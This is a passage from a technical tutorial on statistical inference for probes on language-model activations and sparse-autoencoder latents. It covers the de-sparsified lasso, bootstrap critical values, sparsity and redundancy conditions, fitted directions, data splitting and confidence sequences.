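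Smith interprets the result as greater precision, but it could also be undercoverage, since leaving out a large remainder also makes intervals narrow. Smith's simulations can't show which explanation is right, because they use more examples (1,000) than candidates (600). In those simulations, the estimator with the step 2 regressions had more power for weak effects (82% against 70% in one setting) at a similar false-positive rate. Two reasonable versions of the same idea give different answers about whether the riboflavin data contain any discoveries, so a researcher with 71 examples should report which version produced the list.

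### Logistic probes

Most probes for binary labels use logistic regression, in which each coefficient is a change in the log-odds of the label. Zhang and Cheng extend their method to any smooth convex loss that meets certain conditions, including this one. If π̂_i is the probability that the fitted lasso probe gives to text i, the corrected coefficients are

$$\hat b = \hat\beta + \hat\Theta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\,(y_i-\hat\pi_i),$$

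where x_i is the vector of activations for text i. The matrix Θ̂ approximates the inverse of the activations' second-moment matrix, with each text weighted by π̂_i(1 − π̂_i). The analyst obtains it from the same regressions as in step 2, with these weights.

The bootstrap multiplies each text's contribution, Θ̂_jᵀx_i(y_i − π̂_i), by a normal random number and records the maximum over candidates. It uses each text's own residual, so it allows for the unequal variances of binary labels, unlike Zhang and Cheng's linear version, which uses a single estimate of the error variance.

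The weights cause a new difficulty when the probe is very confident. A text with a fitted probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an ambiguous text with a probability of 0.5. If a probe separates the training texts almost perfectly, as it easily can with 10,000 latents, the few ambiguous texts largely determine Θ̂. The theory also limits the size of the activations and requires the number of non-zero coefficients to grow no faster than in the linear case. Zhang and Cheng prove that the unstudentised intervals are valid in large samples and expect the same for studentised ones, but they simulated only linear models.

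A researcher can instead fit the linear model to the 0/1 labels and use the wild bootstrap with robust standard errors. The coefficients then describe changes in probability instead of log-odds. Dezeure and colleagues' simulations are more relevant to this approach, although none of the simulations used binary labels.

### The cost of 10,001 regressions

The method needs one lasso regression for the labels and one for each candidate, or 10,001 for 10,000 latents. At one second each, they take just under three hours on one processor core. The regressions are independent, so they can run in parallel. Choosing each penalty by ten-fold cross-validation multiplies the computing time by roughly ten.

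The residual and wild bootstraps add little computing time. They keep the activations fixed, so the residuals Z_j stay the same and each draw needs only one new lasso for the labels. At the same speed, a thousand draws add about 17 minutes. Keeping the activations fixed is valid if the linear model is correct. Dezeure and colleagues note that the bootstrap should resample the activations too if the analyst regards the model only as the best linear approximation. Each draw would then have to rerun all 10,000 regressions, and a thousand draws would take almost four months on one core.

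Zhang and Cheng reduce the computation by splitting the data. They use one part to rank candidates by their correlation with the label, keep fewer candidates than there are examples in the other part, and run the full method on that other part. If 100 of 500 texts are used for ranking, at most 399 latents remain, so step 2 needs at most 399 regressions. In their simulations with correlations that fade with distance, splitting raised the chance of detecting a single remaining effect from 61–67% to 72–74%.

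However, the tests are valid only if the ranking keeps every candidate with a non-zero coefficient. When every pair of candidates had a correlation of 0.8, ranking by correlation kept all three such candidates in only 59% of datasets. Fitting a lasso first and then ranking the rest by their correlation with its residuals raised this to 98%, but the false-alarm rate in that setting was still 9 to 11% instead of 5%, slightly higher than without splitting.

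In the linear model, the regressions in step 2 use only activations, so interpretability researchers can run them on unlabelled texts. They can compute activations for as many of these texts as their budget allows, an advantage geneticists usually lack. Zhang and Cheng note that their procedure works with any sufficiently accurate estimate of the inverse covariance matrix. With 100,000 unlabelled texts from the same source as the labelled ones, the examples in step 2 outnumber the 10,000 latents, and the conditions on the inverse covariance become much easier to meet. The sparsity condition doesn't become easier to meet, because the first lasso still has to estimate 10,000 coefficients from 500 labels.

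## Whether probe coefficients are sparse enough

The de-sparsified lasso works only if s0, the number of truly non-zero coefficients, is small compared with √n/(log p · √log|G|), where G is the group of candidates that get intervals. There is no exact cutoff for "small", but the next table gives a sense of scale by evaluating the formula for 10,000 candidates, all of which get intervals (p = |G| = 10,000).

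| Labelled texts | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 36 |

Doubling the value takes four times as many labels. Searching fewer candidates raises it only slightly. With 500 texts and 1,000 candidates, it is still only 1.2.

The condition only describes how fast s0 may grow with n, up to an unknown constant, so these values are not cut-offs. The formula gives 0.65 for the simulations of Dezeure and colleagues and of Zhang and Cheng, which used 100 examples and 500 candidates. The intervals still worked well with 3 non-zero coefficients, but Zhang and Cheng's failed with 15.

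The method worked when the number of non-zero coefficients was 4.6 times the formula's value and failed when it was 23 times that value. If the same multiples applied to 500 texts and 10,000 latents, the method would work with about 4 non-zero coefficients and fail with about 19. This is a rough guide at best, because Dezeure and colleagues drew their candidates from a normal distribution, but most latents are zero on most texts.

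Bühlmann and van de Geer (2015), in *High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models*, prove that the individual estimates are also approximately normal when many coefficients are non-zero, provided the sizes of the coefficients fall off quickly enough.

### Sparsity depends on the basis

Whether a probe's coefficients are sparse depends on the basis, the set of coordinates that describes the activations. Suppose a label equals the activation of one neuron in a layer of 4,096, so s0, the number of nonzero coefficients, is 1. A rotation of the activations can spread that neuron evenly over 4,096 new coordinates. A probe on the rotated activations can make the same predictions, but it needs 4,096 coefficients of size 1/64. The sum of their absolute values, which the lasso penalises, is 64 instead of 1.

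Moving from neurons to latents has a similar effect. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) writes an activation vector x as a constant b plus a sum of the latents' directions d_i, each multiplied by the latent's activation f_i. If w holds the weights of a probe on x, and the autoencoder reconstructs x perfectly, then

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

The coefficient on latent i is w · d_i, which is zero only if the latent's direction is exactly perpendicular to w. A probe that reads a single neuron is therefore usually dense over latents. A probe that reads a single latent is also usually dense over neurons, because an autoencoder usually computes each latent from a weighted sum of all the activations it receives.

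There is some reason to expect probe coefficients to be sparse over neurons. The model applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so individual neurons can have a meaning that arbitrary directions lack. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) by probing for two-word phrases such as "prime factors". The best 50 single neurons in a layer predicted the phrases better than the best 50 coordinates of a random basis. This argument does not apply to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because the model applies no such function to its coordinates.

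In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, the economists Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) measured how much the choice of basis can matter by reanalysing three published studies that relied on sparsity to handle many control variables. They changed details that make no difference to least squares, such as which category of a variable serves as the baseline. In one study, with 4,903 observations and 2,252 controls, the main estimate ranged from 0.242 to 0.657, compared with an original standard error of 0.167. They also calculated, in three stylised examples, that a randomly chosen coding is unlikely to be sparse, and that the probability falls rapidly as n grows.

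For a probe on latents, the corresponding choices include the autoencoder, its width and the scaling of its latents. Anyone who claims that a concept is sparse should report all of these choices.

### How many neurons or latents a concept needs

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 dimensions of a multilingual BERT model by how well they predicted grammatical attributes, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In about half of the combinations, one kind of probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than another kind did with its own best ranking, partly because one of the probes tended to memorise words. A probe's accuracy on k neurons therefore depends on the probe as well as on the neurons.

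Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on at most k neurons, reducing k from 256 to 1, for over 100 features in seven Pythia models. The number of neurons needed varied enormously by feature. One neuron was enough to recognise French text, and the summed activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from other word combinations. But a probe for false factual statements kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this probe detected activity caused by an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

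Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison for latents in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and used activations from the last token of each prompt, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they fitted a logistic probe to the k latents whose mean activation differed most between the classes. Average performance improved as k increased, so they used k = 16 for interpretable probes and k = 128 for performance. With their standard 1,024 training examples and an autoencoder of about 16,000 latents, the sparsity formula gives 1.1.

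Even the larger latent probes did worse than ordinary probes on the raw activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each task, a latent probe was best in 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding latent probes to the methods they could choose from slightly lowered average test performance. On test data, latent probes beat the ordinary ones in 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6% in a subset of 60 tasks, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens.

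This is evidence that a few latents do not contain everything a model represents about a typical label. It does not show how many coefficients a probe on all latents would need, because the autoencoder may have lost part of the information. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) suggests that autoencoders systematically miss some parts of activation space, and that these parts contain inherently dense features.

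Newer autoencoders have not clearly made sparse probes more accurate. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new training objective with the standard one on 113 tasks and finds that probes on one, two and five latents predict the labels no better. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that a dictionary designed to be more consistent between training runs performs close to the best autoencoders with one or five latents. If different dictionaries do about equally well, good sparse accuracy can't identify one of them as the basis in which the concept is truly sparse.

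None of these studies measured s0. Enkhbayar came closest to a direct count, reporting 129 sentiment latents from a test that accounts for the other latents. The formula gives 4.1 for that study's 4,096 sentences and 512 candidates.

### Redundant latents and shared factors

The theory also requires that no candidate be nearly determined by the others. For two latents with correlation ρ, the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is 1 − ρ, and the overlap multiplies the least-squares standard error of each coefficient by 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. The de-sparsified lasso can hide this problem because its penalty keeps the standard errors small and leaves the estimates biased instead, as it did for the exact copies A and B.

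Redundancy is common in real models. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that duplicate others in the dataset. They also describe neuron splitting, in which a larger model may replace one neuron for capitalised text with separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. A probe for capitalised text would then need several coefficients instead of one.

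Checking pairs of latents for high correlations can miss linear dependence among larger sets. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for capitalised text and 20 specialised ones whose activations sum to the general latent's. If the 20 are independent and have equal variance, the general latent's correlation with each is only 1/√20, or about 0.22. But the 21 latents are linearly dependent, so the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is zero and their coefficients have no unique values.

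Sun and colleagues found another kind of overlap among latents that fire often. These tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, one for positive values of some quantity z and the other for negative values. If z is normally distributed around zero, and each latent records the magnitude of z on its own side and is zero otherwise, their correlation is −0.47, which is not a problem for the eigenvalue condition. But a label that depends linearly on z needs both latents, with coefficients of opposite sign, so each such quantity adds two to s0.

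A shared factor is something that affects many candidates at once, such as a document's topic or length. Fu and Jiang (2025), in *Transfer learning for high-dimensional Factor-augmented sparse linear model*, describe such data by

$$x = Bf + u,$$

where f contains a few unobserved factors, B says how strongly each factor affects each candidate, and u is the part of the activations that the factors do not explain.

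If a single factor gives every pair of 10,000 latents a correlation of 0.8, the best linear prediction of one latent from the others gives each of them a weight of about 0.0001. These weights sum to about 1, which is within Dezeure and colleagues' limit on total weight, but too many of them are non-zero to meet Zhang and Cheng's limit on the number of non-zero weights.

A factor that affects the label directly reduces sparsity more. For instance, longer comments might be more likely to be toxic, whatever their content. Since the probe has no column for length, its best fit estimates length from the latents, with a small weight on every latent that length affects. The joint coefficients are then dense even if only three latents matter once length is known.

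### When the linear model is wrong

A label's average is rarely an exact weighted sum of activations. Bühlmann and van de Geer show that the method then estimates the best linear approximation,

$$\beta^0 = \arg\min_\beta\ E\Big(f(X)-\sum_j X_j\beta_j\Big)^2,$$

where f(X) is the true average label for a text with activations X. The coefficient of latent j is proportional to the partial correlation between the latent and the label, which is their correlation after removing the linear effects of all other latents. A non-zero coefficient means that the latent improves the best linear prediction, even if the true function doesn't depend on it.

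For example, suppose there are three equally common kinds of text, on which latent A has activations 0, 1 and 2. The label is 1 when A is active and 0 otherwise. Latent B is 1 on the second kind of text and 0 on the others. The best linear predictor of the label is 0.5A + 0.5B. B gets a coefficient of 0.5 because the label is the same whether A is weakly or strongly active, which a linear function of A alone can't fit.

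The best linear approximation can be much less sparse than the true function. Bühlmann and van de Geer prove an upper limit for latents that fall into independent blocks. If the true function depends on m latents and no block has more than b, at most b²m coefficients are non-zero. The limit can be tightened to bm, because a latent in a block with no relevant latents is unrelated to both the label and the relevant latents, so its coefficient is zero. Three relevant latents in blocks of ten could then make up to 30 coefficients non-zero, ten times as many latents as the true function uses. If the activations are jointly normal, only latents that the true function depends on can have non-zero coefficients, but latents that are zero on most texts are far from normal.

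The approximation also makes the usual standard error formula invalid for randomly sampled texts, but the robust standard error that Dezeure and colleagues recommend for unequal variances still works under the conditions of Bühlmann and van de Geer. Those conditions still include sparsity.

### Checking sparsity and redundancy

The most direct check is a sparsity curve, which plots a probe's test accuracy against the number of latents it uses. For k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to a few hundred, the analyst chooses the best k latents on the training documents alone, fits a probe to them, and measures its accuracy on the test documents. An ordinary probe on the raw activations is the baseline. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* shows how to summarise such results over many tasks. It averages results over ten random seeds within each task, then resamples 60 families of related tasks, so that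 similar tasks don't count as independent evidence.

If the curve is still rising at k = 100, the coefficients are too dense for a few hundred texts. A flat curve is much weaker evidence that they are sparse. Suppose one latent explains 60% of the variance of a score, and 1,000 others, uncorrelated with it and with each other, explain 2% in total. With 500 test texts, the sampling error of the share of variance explained is about 3 percentage points, so the curve would look flat from k = 1.

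The 1,000 small coefficients can still invalidate the intervals. If the score and the latents have variance 1, each of these coefficients is about 0.0045. Consider another latent, whose true coefficient is zero and whose correlation with each of the 1,000 is 0.02. These correlations are too small for the penalised regressions to remove, so the latent's estimate has a bias of

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.0045 = 0.09,

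or 3.2 standard errors. An analyst who uses the critical value of 4.56 would falsely report this latent in about 8% of datasets, when the Bonferroni allowance for one candidate is 0.0005%. Accurate sparse prediction therefore does not prove that the true coefficients are sparse.

Large dictionaries make good sparse predictions easy to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with randomly initialised, frozen components predict concepts from a single latent about as well as fully trained ones. It attributes this partly to dictionary size, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Testing the chosen latent on held-out texts rules out matches that are accidents of the sample, but not those that hold throughout the population. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected "living room" in English sentences with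 an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.) Its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French.

To check stability, the analyst refits the lasso on 100 random halves of the documents and counts how often each latent gets a non-zero coefficient. Near-duplicate latents tend to replace each other from one half to the next, so neither is selected consistently. A latent that is selected every time probably has a large coefficient or is a good proxy for something that does. The counts give no information about the many coefficients that are too small for the lasso to select.

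**Size of the regression residuals.** For each latent, the analyst computes the share of its variance that the other latents cannot predict on new texts. In the example of the 20 specialised latents, this share is zero for the general latent, although no correlation exceeds 0.22. If the share is 1%, the latent's coefficient in a regression without a penalty would have a standard error ten times as large as if the other latents predicted none of its variance. Both the regressions and this check can use unlabelled texts.

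Formal tests of sparsity are of limited use here. Kolesár and colleagues compare the lasso's residuals with those of least squares, since a sparse model should fit almost as well. Both of their tests require fewer candidates than examples, and both tended to reject sparsity in the three economic studies. They cite another test, by Carpentier and Verzelen, that allows more candidates than examples, but the user must specify in advance the number of non-zero coefficients to test.

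An ideal confidence set for the probe coefficients would be small when they are sparse and grow automatically when they are not. *Confidence sets in sparse regression* (Nickl and van de Geer, 2012) proves that in some cases such sets exist only if the analyst first rules out some possible coefficient vectors. A researcher who reports joint coefficients therefore has to defend sparsity partly with knowledge from outside the dataset.

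### Alternatives when sparsity is doubtful

If the coefficients are dense because the latents share a few factors, the analyst can estimate those factors and remove them. Fu and Jiang build on a factor-adjusted regression that Fan and colleagues proposed in 2024. The analyst estimates the factors by the leading principal components of the activations, subtracts from each latent the part that these components predict, and regresses the label on both the components and the remainders. Only the coefficients of the remainders have to be sparse. Fu and Jiang provide simultaneous intervals for these coefficients and show how to use related labelled datasets to improve the estimates.

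The method assumes that each factor affects a substantial share of all candidates, that the remainders are only weakly correlated, and that their tails are light. The last assumption is doubtful for latents that rarely fire. Fu and Jiang also prove that some error remains even with unlimited data, because different factor models can produce the same observations. This error matters little in a large search, since the lower limit on the total absolute error is of order s0/p, or 0.0005 for 5 non-zero coefficients (s0) among 10,000 candidates (p).

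Other methods allow the coefficients to be dense. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Inference in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models via Local Conditional Sparsity*, assume instead that each candidate has only a few neighbours, which are the other candidates with non-zero weights in its best linear prediction. They find the neighbours of candidate j with a lasso, which can also use unlabelled texts, and then regress the label on j and its neighbours alone by least squares. The part of candidate j that its neighbours can't predict is uncorrelated with all the remaining candidates, so leaving those out adds noise but no bias, even if thousands of them affect the label.

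The number of neighbours must be small compared with √n, which is about 22 for 500 texts, and each neighbour's weight must be large enough for the lasso to detect. A shared factor violates the assumption by making every candidate a neighbour of every other, and the latent with 1,000 correlations of 0.02 violates it too. The theory of Xiong and colleagues also covers only one coefficient at a time, so intervals for 10,000 coefficients would need a further correction.

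*Linear Hypothesis Testing in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2016) tests a hypothesis about dense coefficients by replacing it with an equivalent statement about an average, which the analyst can estimate without first estimating all the coefficients accurately. This method, too, is for testing a particular hypothesis, not for searching a dictionary.

Testing coefficients in groups helps when candidates are redundant. Dezeure and colleagues test whether all the coefficients in a group are zero by comparing the group's largest |t| with the same maximum in each bootstrap draw, and one set of draws is enough for any number of groups. For the duplicates A and B, the largest estimate is 2 whichever one the lasso selects, so the conclusion that the pair matters does not depend on that selection. The analyst has to form the groups without looking at the labels. The formal theory does not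 cover exact copies, so it is safer to merge them into one candidate before fitting. Both approaches still require the other coefficients to be sparse.

With a few hundred labelled texts, per-candidate effects are usually the better choice. Their confidence intervals don't require sparsity and can be correct for both latents in a near-duplicate pair. To adjust for a confounder such as document length, the researcher can fit a separate small regression for each latent that includes the confounder and two or three other named controls. The multiplier bootstrap applies to those coefficients as well. The researcher can still report the joint probe's accuracy on held-out texts, which doesn't depend on sparsity either.

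## Directions learned from the data and choices made after looking

The intervals so far have been for candidates fixed before anyone looked at the labels, such as the neurons of a layer or the latents of a published autoencoder. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) starts with such a list, comparing all 24,576 latents of a GPT-2 Small autoencoder between prompts on which the model fails and prompts on which it succeeds, with a Bonferroni-Holm correction. It also ranks the latents by effect size and fits logistic regressions to the top 1, 5, 10 and so on up to 100. Each regression defines a new direction that was not fixed in advance, because the labels determine both the choice of latents and their weights.

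If an autoencoder is trained on the labelled texts without using the labels, its latents still form a fixed list. Shuffling the labels would leave the latents unchanged, so a permutation test over them remains exact.

### What fitting can find in noise

Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 and none related to the label. The simplest learned direction is the difference between the two class means. With 250 texts in each class, each entry of this difference has a standard deviation of 0.089, so the vector has a length of about 0.089 × √4096 = 5.7. If a researcher projects the same 500 texts onto this direction, the class means will differ by 5.7 standard deviations, which is 64 standard errors. On new texts, the average difference along this direction is zero.

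The critical value of 4.56 for 10,000 fixed candidates gives no protection when the direction is fitted to the data. Simultaneous intervals cover whichever candidate a researcher picks from the list, but a fitted direction can come from anywhere in a continuum, and nearly all of those directions are not on the list. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, which reduces the inflation. But even if they behaved like 100 independent dimensions, pure noise would still produce a difference of about 10 standard errors along the fitted direction.

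More flexible probes can do worse. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) explains that once the number of dimensions reaches n − 1, there are directions along which all training examples of a class have exactly the same projection. Statisticians call this data piling. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes the direction that puts the two piles as far apart as possible. The standard error along it is zero, so the classes differ by infinitely many standard errors, even with placebo labels.

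### The cost of covering every direction

Scheffé's method gives simultaneous intervals for all directions at once. Let D be the estimated difference in means, δ the true difference and S the covariance matrix of D. The squared error along direction v, measured in standard errors, has a maximum that the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives directly:

$$\max_v \frac{\big(v^\top (D-\delta)\big)^2}{v^\top S v} = (D-\delta)^\top S^{-1}(D-\delta).$$

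If D is normal and S is known, the right-hand side has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, its 95th percentile is about 4,246, so the critical value is √4246 = 65.2, just above the 64 standard errors that the difference in means reaches on pure noise. With 250 texts per class, each interval extends 5.8 standard deviations on either side of its estimate. Making the intervals as narrow as those for 10,000 fixed candidates would take about 200 times as many texts.

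The formula requires the inverse of S, but in practice S is unknown and has to be estimated. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 texts in two classes has rank at most 498, so it has no inverse in 4,096 dimensions. The method becomes usable, and sometimes efficient, if the researcher first restricts the search to a few dimensions chosen without the labels, such as the leading principal components of unlabelled texts.

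| Dimensions searched | Critical value, covariance known | Critical value, covariance estimated from 500 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| 400 | 21 | 51 |
| 4,096 | 65 | cannot be computed |

Covering every direction in a 10-dimensional space takes a slightly smaller critical value than covering 10,000 fixed latents. Beyond about 50 dimensions, the intervals are too wide for most purposes. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014) notes that such critical values are valid for any selected quantity, but may be much too conservative for the selection procedure actually used.

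Many researchers choose a few latents and fit a probe to those alone, instead of fitting all 4,096 dimensions. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, point out that a coefficient's meaning then depends on which other variables are in the probe. Their method gives simultaneous intervals for every coefficient in every probe the researcher could have chosen, even by eye. If the researcher may use any subset of the variables, the critical value can grow as fast as √p, although it is always below Scheffé's. If every probe has at most a fixed number of variables, the critical value grows only like √(log p), as *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) shows.

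With 10,000 latents and at most three per probe, there are about 500 billion coefficients, and Bonferroni gives a critical value of 7.4. That is far below 65, but it relies on a tail probability of one in ten trillion, and a normal approximation based on 500 texts can't be trusted that far into the tail. Berk and colleagues assume normal errors with equal variances, and binary labels satisfy neither assumption.

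### What a held-out accuracy interval certifies

The usual remedy is to fit the probe on some of the texts and evaluate it on the rest. The held-out texts did not influence the choice of direction, so the evaluation involves a single fixed direction, and an ordinary interval with a critical value of 1.96 is valid.

In a variant of the example with 4,096 independent dimensions, the class means really do differ, by 4 standard deviations along one direction. The best possible probe is then 97.7% accurate. A difference-in-means probe fitted to 250 of the texts is about 81% accurate, and the other 250 texts give an interval for its accuracy from about 76% to 86%. The true difference between the classes along the fitted direction is about 1.8 standard deviations. The held-out interval for that difference extends 0.25 standard deviations on either side, compared with 5.8 for Scheffé's interval.

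The accuracy interval estimates the share of texts from the same population that this particular probe classifies correctly, but it gives very little information about the direction. If a second researcher fitted the same kind of probe to the other 250 texts, it would also be about 81% accurate, but its direction would be about 79 degrees from the first, nearly perpendicular. Anyone interpreting a direction should therefore report the angle between probes fitted to separate halves of the data.

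More data would make these two probes converge, but it would not help with exact duplicates such as latents A and B, because a probe can divide its weight between them in any way.

High probe accuracy does not show that the model learned anything about the label. Méloux and colleagues averaged the token representations in each of 300 film-review sentences, using a BERT model with random weights, and a simple probe still predicted sentiment with better than trivial cross-validated accuracy. This accuracy may well be real, since random weights can preserve information about which words a sentence contains.

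### Layers, token positions, pooling rules and dictionaries

A search usually involves more choices than which latent to report. Suppose a researcher tries 26 layers, three pooling rules (the mean over tokens, the maximum and the last token) and two dictionaries of 10,000 latents for each layer, for a total of 156 configurations. If the researcher corrects for 10,000 candidates within each configuration and then reports the most interesting one, each configuration still has a 5% chance of a false report. If the configurations were independent, at least one would produce a false report in more than 99.9% of datasets.

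One solution is to treat the candidates from all 156 configurations as a single family of 1.56 million. The Bonferroni critical value then rises from 4.56 to 5.53, which makes the intervals 21% wider. Offsetting this would take about 47% more texts. A bootstrap that gives each text one multiplier, shared across all configurations, may have a smaller critical value, because the same latent under two pooling rules, or similar latents in neighbouring layers, will often be highly correlated.

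The alternative is to choose the configuration on separate texts. If 100 of the 500 texts are set aside for this, an effect of 0.4 standard deviations in the chosen configuration has a 29% chance of being detected in the remaining 400. Testing all 1.56 million candidates on all 500 texts, with a Bonferroni correction, gives a 14% chance. Separate texts are therefore better if 100 of them are enough to find the right configuration more than about half the time. However, an effect that appears in several layers has several chances of being detected when all candidates are tested, and a smaller critical value from the bootstrap would also favour testing them all.

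The same problem arises in sweeps over learned probes. Suppose a researcher fits 78 probes, one for each layer and pooling rule, and reports the best accuracy on 250 held-out texts. If the probes are independent and all perform at chance, that best accuracy will be around 58%. To correct for this, the researcher can treat the 78 fitted probes as a fixed list for the held-out texts, with a critical value of at most 3.41, or choose among them on a third set of texts.

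Researchers also change their scoring rules after seeing results. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) first ranked latents by firing frequency, which returned latents that were always on and whose top token was "the". It then scored them by how much more common a token is when the latent fires, which returned latents for tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times. If a latent fires on every occurrence of a token, this ratio equals the total number of tokens divided by the number of times the latent fires, regardless of how rare the token is. The study therefore added a minimum of 60 occurrences. These changes could not bias the final test, because the study used 60% of its 1,200 sequences to train the autoencoder, 20% to score latents and a separate 20% for the test.

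Other studies fix more of their choices in advance. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) sets its rules for discovery, validation and the final verdict beforehand, and chooses the latents for its sparse probes on a discovery split. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation, and they mark which analyses they specified beforehand and which they added later. Because they scaled some of their edits using the evaluation prompts, they call the resulting comparisons descriptive.

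### Splitting the data or testing everything

Splitting the data is optional when the candidates form a fixed list, and it usually reduces power. For example, a study might have 500 balanced texts, 10,000 independent candidates and a latent with a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

Testing everything at once on all 500 texts has a power of 0.46, as before, because the effect is 4.47 standard errors, slightly below the critical value of 4.565.

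Now suppose the researcher uses half the texts to find the top 20 candidates and the other half to test them. In each half the standard error is 0.126, so the effect is only 3.16 standard errors.

1. To reach the top 20 of 10,000, the latent has to exceed a value that about 0.2% of unrelated latents exceed, which is 3.09 standard errors. The probability is Φ(3.16 − 3.09) = 0.53.
2. A Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates gives a critical value of 3.02 in the second half. The probability of passing is Φ(3.16 − 3.02) = 0.56.
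3. The halves are independent, so the power is 0.53 × 0.56 = 0.29.

| True effect, in standard deviations | All 10,000 tested on 500 texts | Top 20 from one half, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 91% |

With equal halves, changing the shortlist's length from 20 would not help much, because a shorter list is harder to enter and a longer one needs a higher critical value in the second half. Swapping the halves and reporting whatever passes in either order would not help, because the two orders have to share the 5% error probability, which leaves a power of about 0.28.

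Splitting the data is still better in several situations. The clearest is when the direction is learned, because the only alternative that covers every possible direction is Scheffé's method. Another is when researchers can't reconstruct everything they tried, and so can't list the full family.

Screening on separate texts can also raise the power when it doesn't use up texts needed for the final test. Suppose a classifier has already labelled another 500 texts, and its labels show the same effect but are not trustworthy enough for the final test. Screening on those texts and testing 20 candidates on all 500 properly labelled ones raises the power from 0.46 to 0.85. If the classifier's labels were good enough to pool with the others, one test on all 1,000 texts would have a power of 0.96.

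Splitting may also be preferable when the main interest is the size of a selected effect. The intervals for the 20 shortlisted candidates extend 0.38 standard deviations on either side, slightly less than the 0.41 for all 10,000, although they use half the texts. They also keep their coverage conditional on which candidates were shortlisted, the property Neufeld and colleagues want. If only one candidate were shortlisted, the half-width would be 0.25. For rare latents, though, splitting halves a number of firings that is already small.

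### Testing written hypotheses on held-out texts

Splitting the data also makes sense when testing a candidate is expensive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method that produces short written hypotheses about what predicts a label. For example, a hypothesis about which headlines get fewer clicks is "asks a question directly to the reader".

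The method trains an autoencoder with about a thousand latents on text embeddings. It then fits a lasso that predicts the labels from the latents, adjusting the penalty until exactly 20 coefficients are non-zero. For each of the 20 selected latents, a language model proposes several descriptions based on texts that activate the latent strongly and texts that activate it weakly. The method keeps the description that best predicts which group each text belongs to. All of these steps use training and validation data.

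A second language model records whether each held-out text fits each description. Movva and colleagues then regress the label on these 20 yes-or-no variables together and count the coefficients with p-values below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Ordinary regression works here because there are only 20 variables and between 4,400 and 12,000 held-out examples, and the sparsity of the original lasso no longer matters.

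On three datasets (headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress), 45 of the 60 hypotheses passed, compared with at most 24 under each of three other methods. The correction covers each dataset's 20 hypotheses separately, so the chance of at least one false report across all 60 could be as high as 15%, although that would hardly change the conclusion from 45 discoveries.

The held-out test is about the written description, not the latent. Movva and colleagues prove that the two are related. Let S be the absolute difference in the average label (scaled from 0 to 1) between texts that have a property and texts that don't. Then

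$$S(\text{description}) \ge S(\text{latent}) - \frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\text{precision})}{\min(q_1, q_2)},$$

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of texts that do not fit the description and that do not activate the latent. For rare properties the denominator is close to 1. With a recall and precision of 0.8, the guarantee loses 0.2, but the significant headline hypotheses have differences of only 0.09 to 0.26. The theorem therefore guarantees little for effects of this size, and the direct test of the description is necessary.

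### Looking at results as they arrive

A researcher who keeps checking held-out data can still get too many false positives. If someone tests one true null hypothesis at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate is about 19%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the guarantee behind a p-value can fail when the decision to continue depends on earlier results.

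This matters most for ablation and patching experiments, since a researcher can always run the model on more prompts. (Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another.) Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the single confidence interval with a confidence sequence, which is an interval C_n for every sample size n such that

$$P(\theta \in C_n \ \text{for all}\ n \ge 1) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

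The researcher can then look after every prompt and stop for any reason.

Here θ is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated population of prompts and a stated distribution of interventions. The simplest construction divides the error probability α among all sample sizes, giving 6α/(π²n²) to size n, and applies Hoeffding's inequality at each size. At 500 prompts, the 95% interval extends 0.129 on either side of the sample mean, compared with 0.061 for a Hoeffding interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

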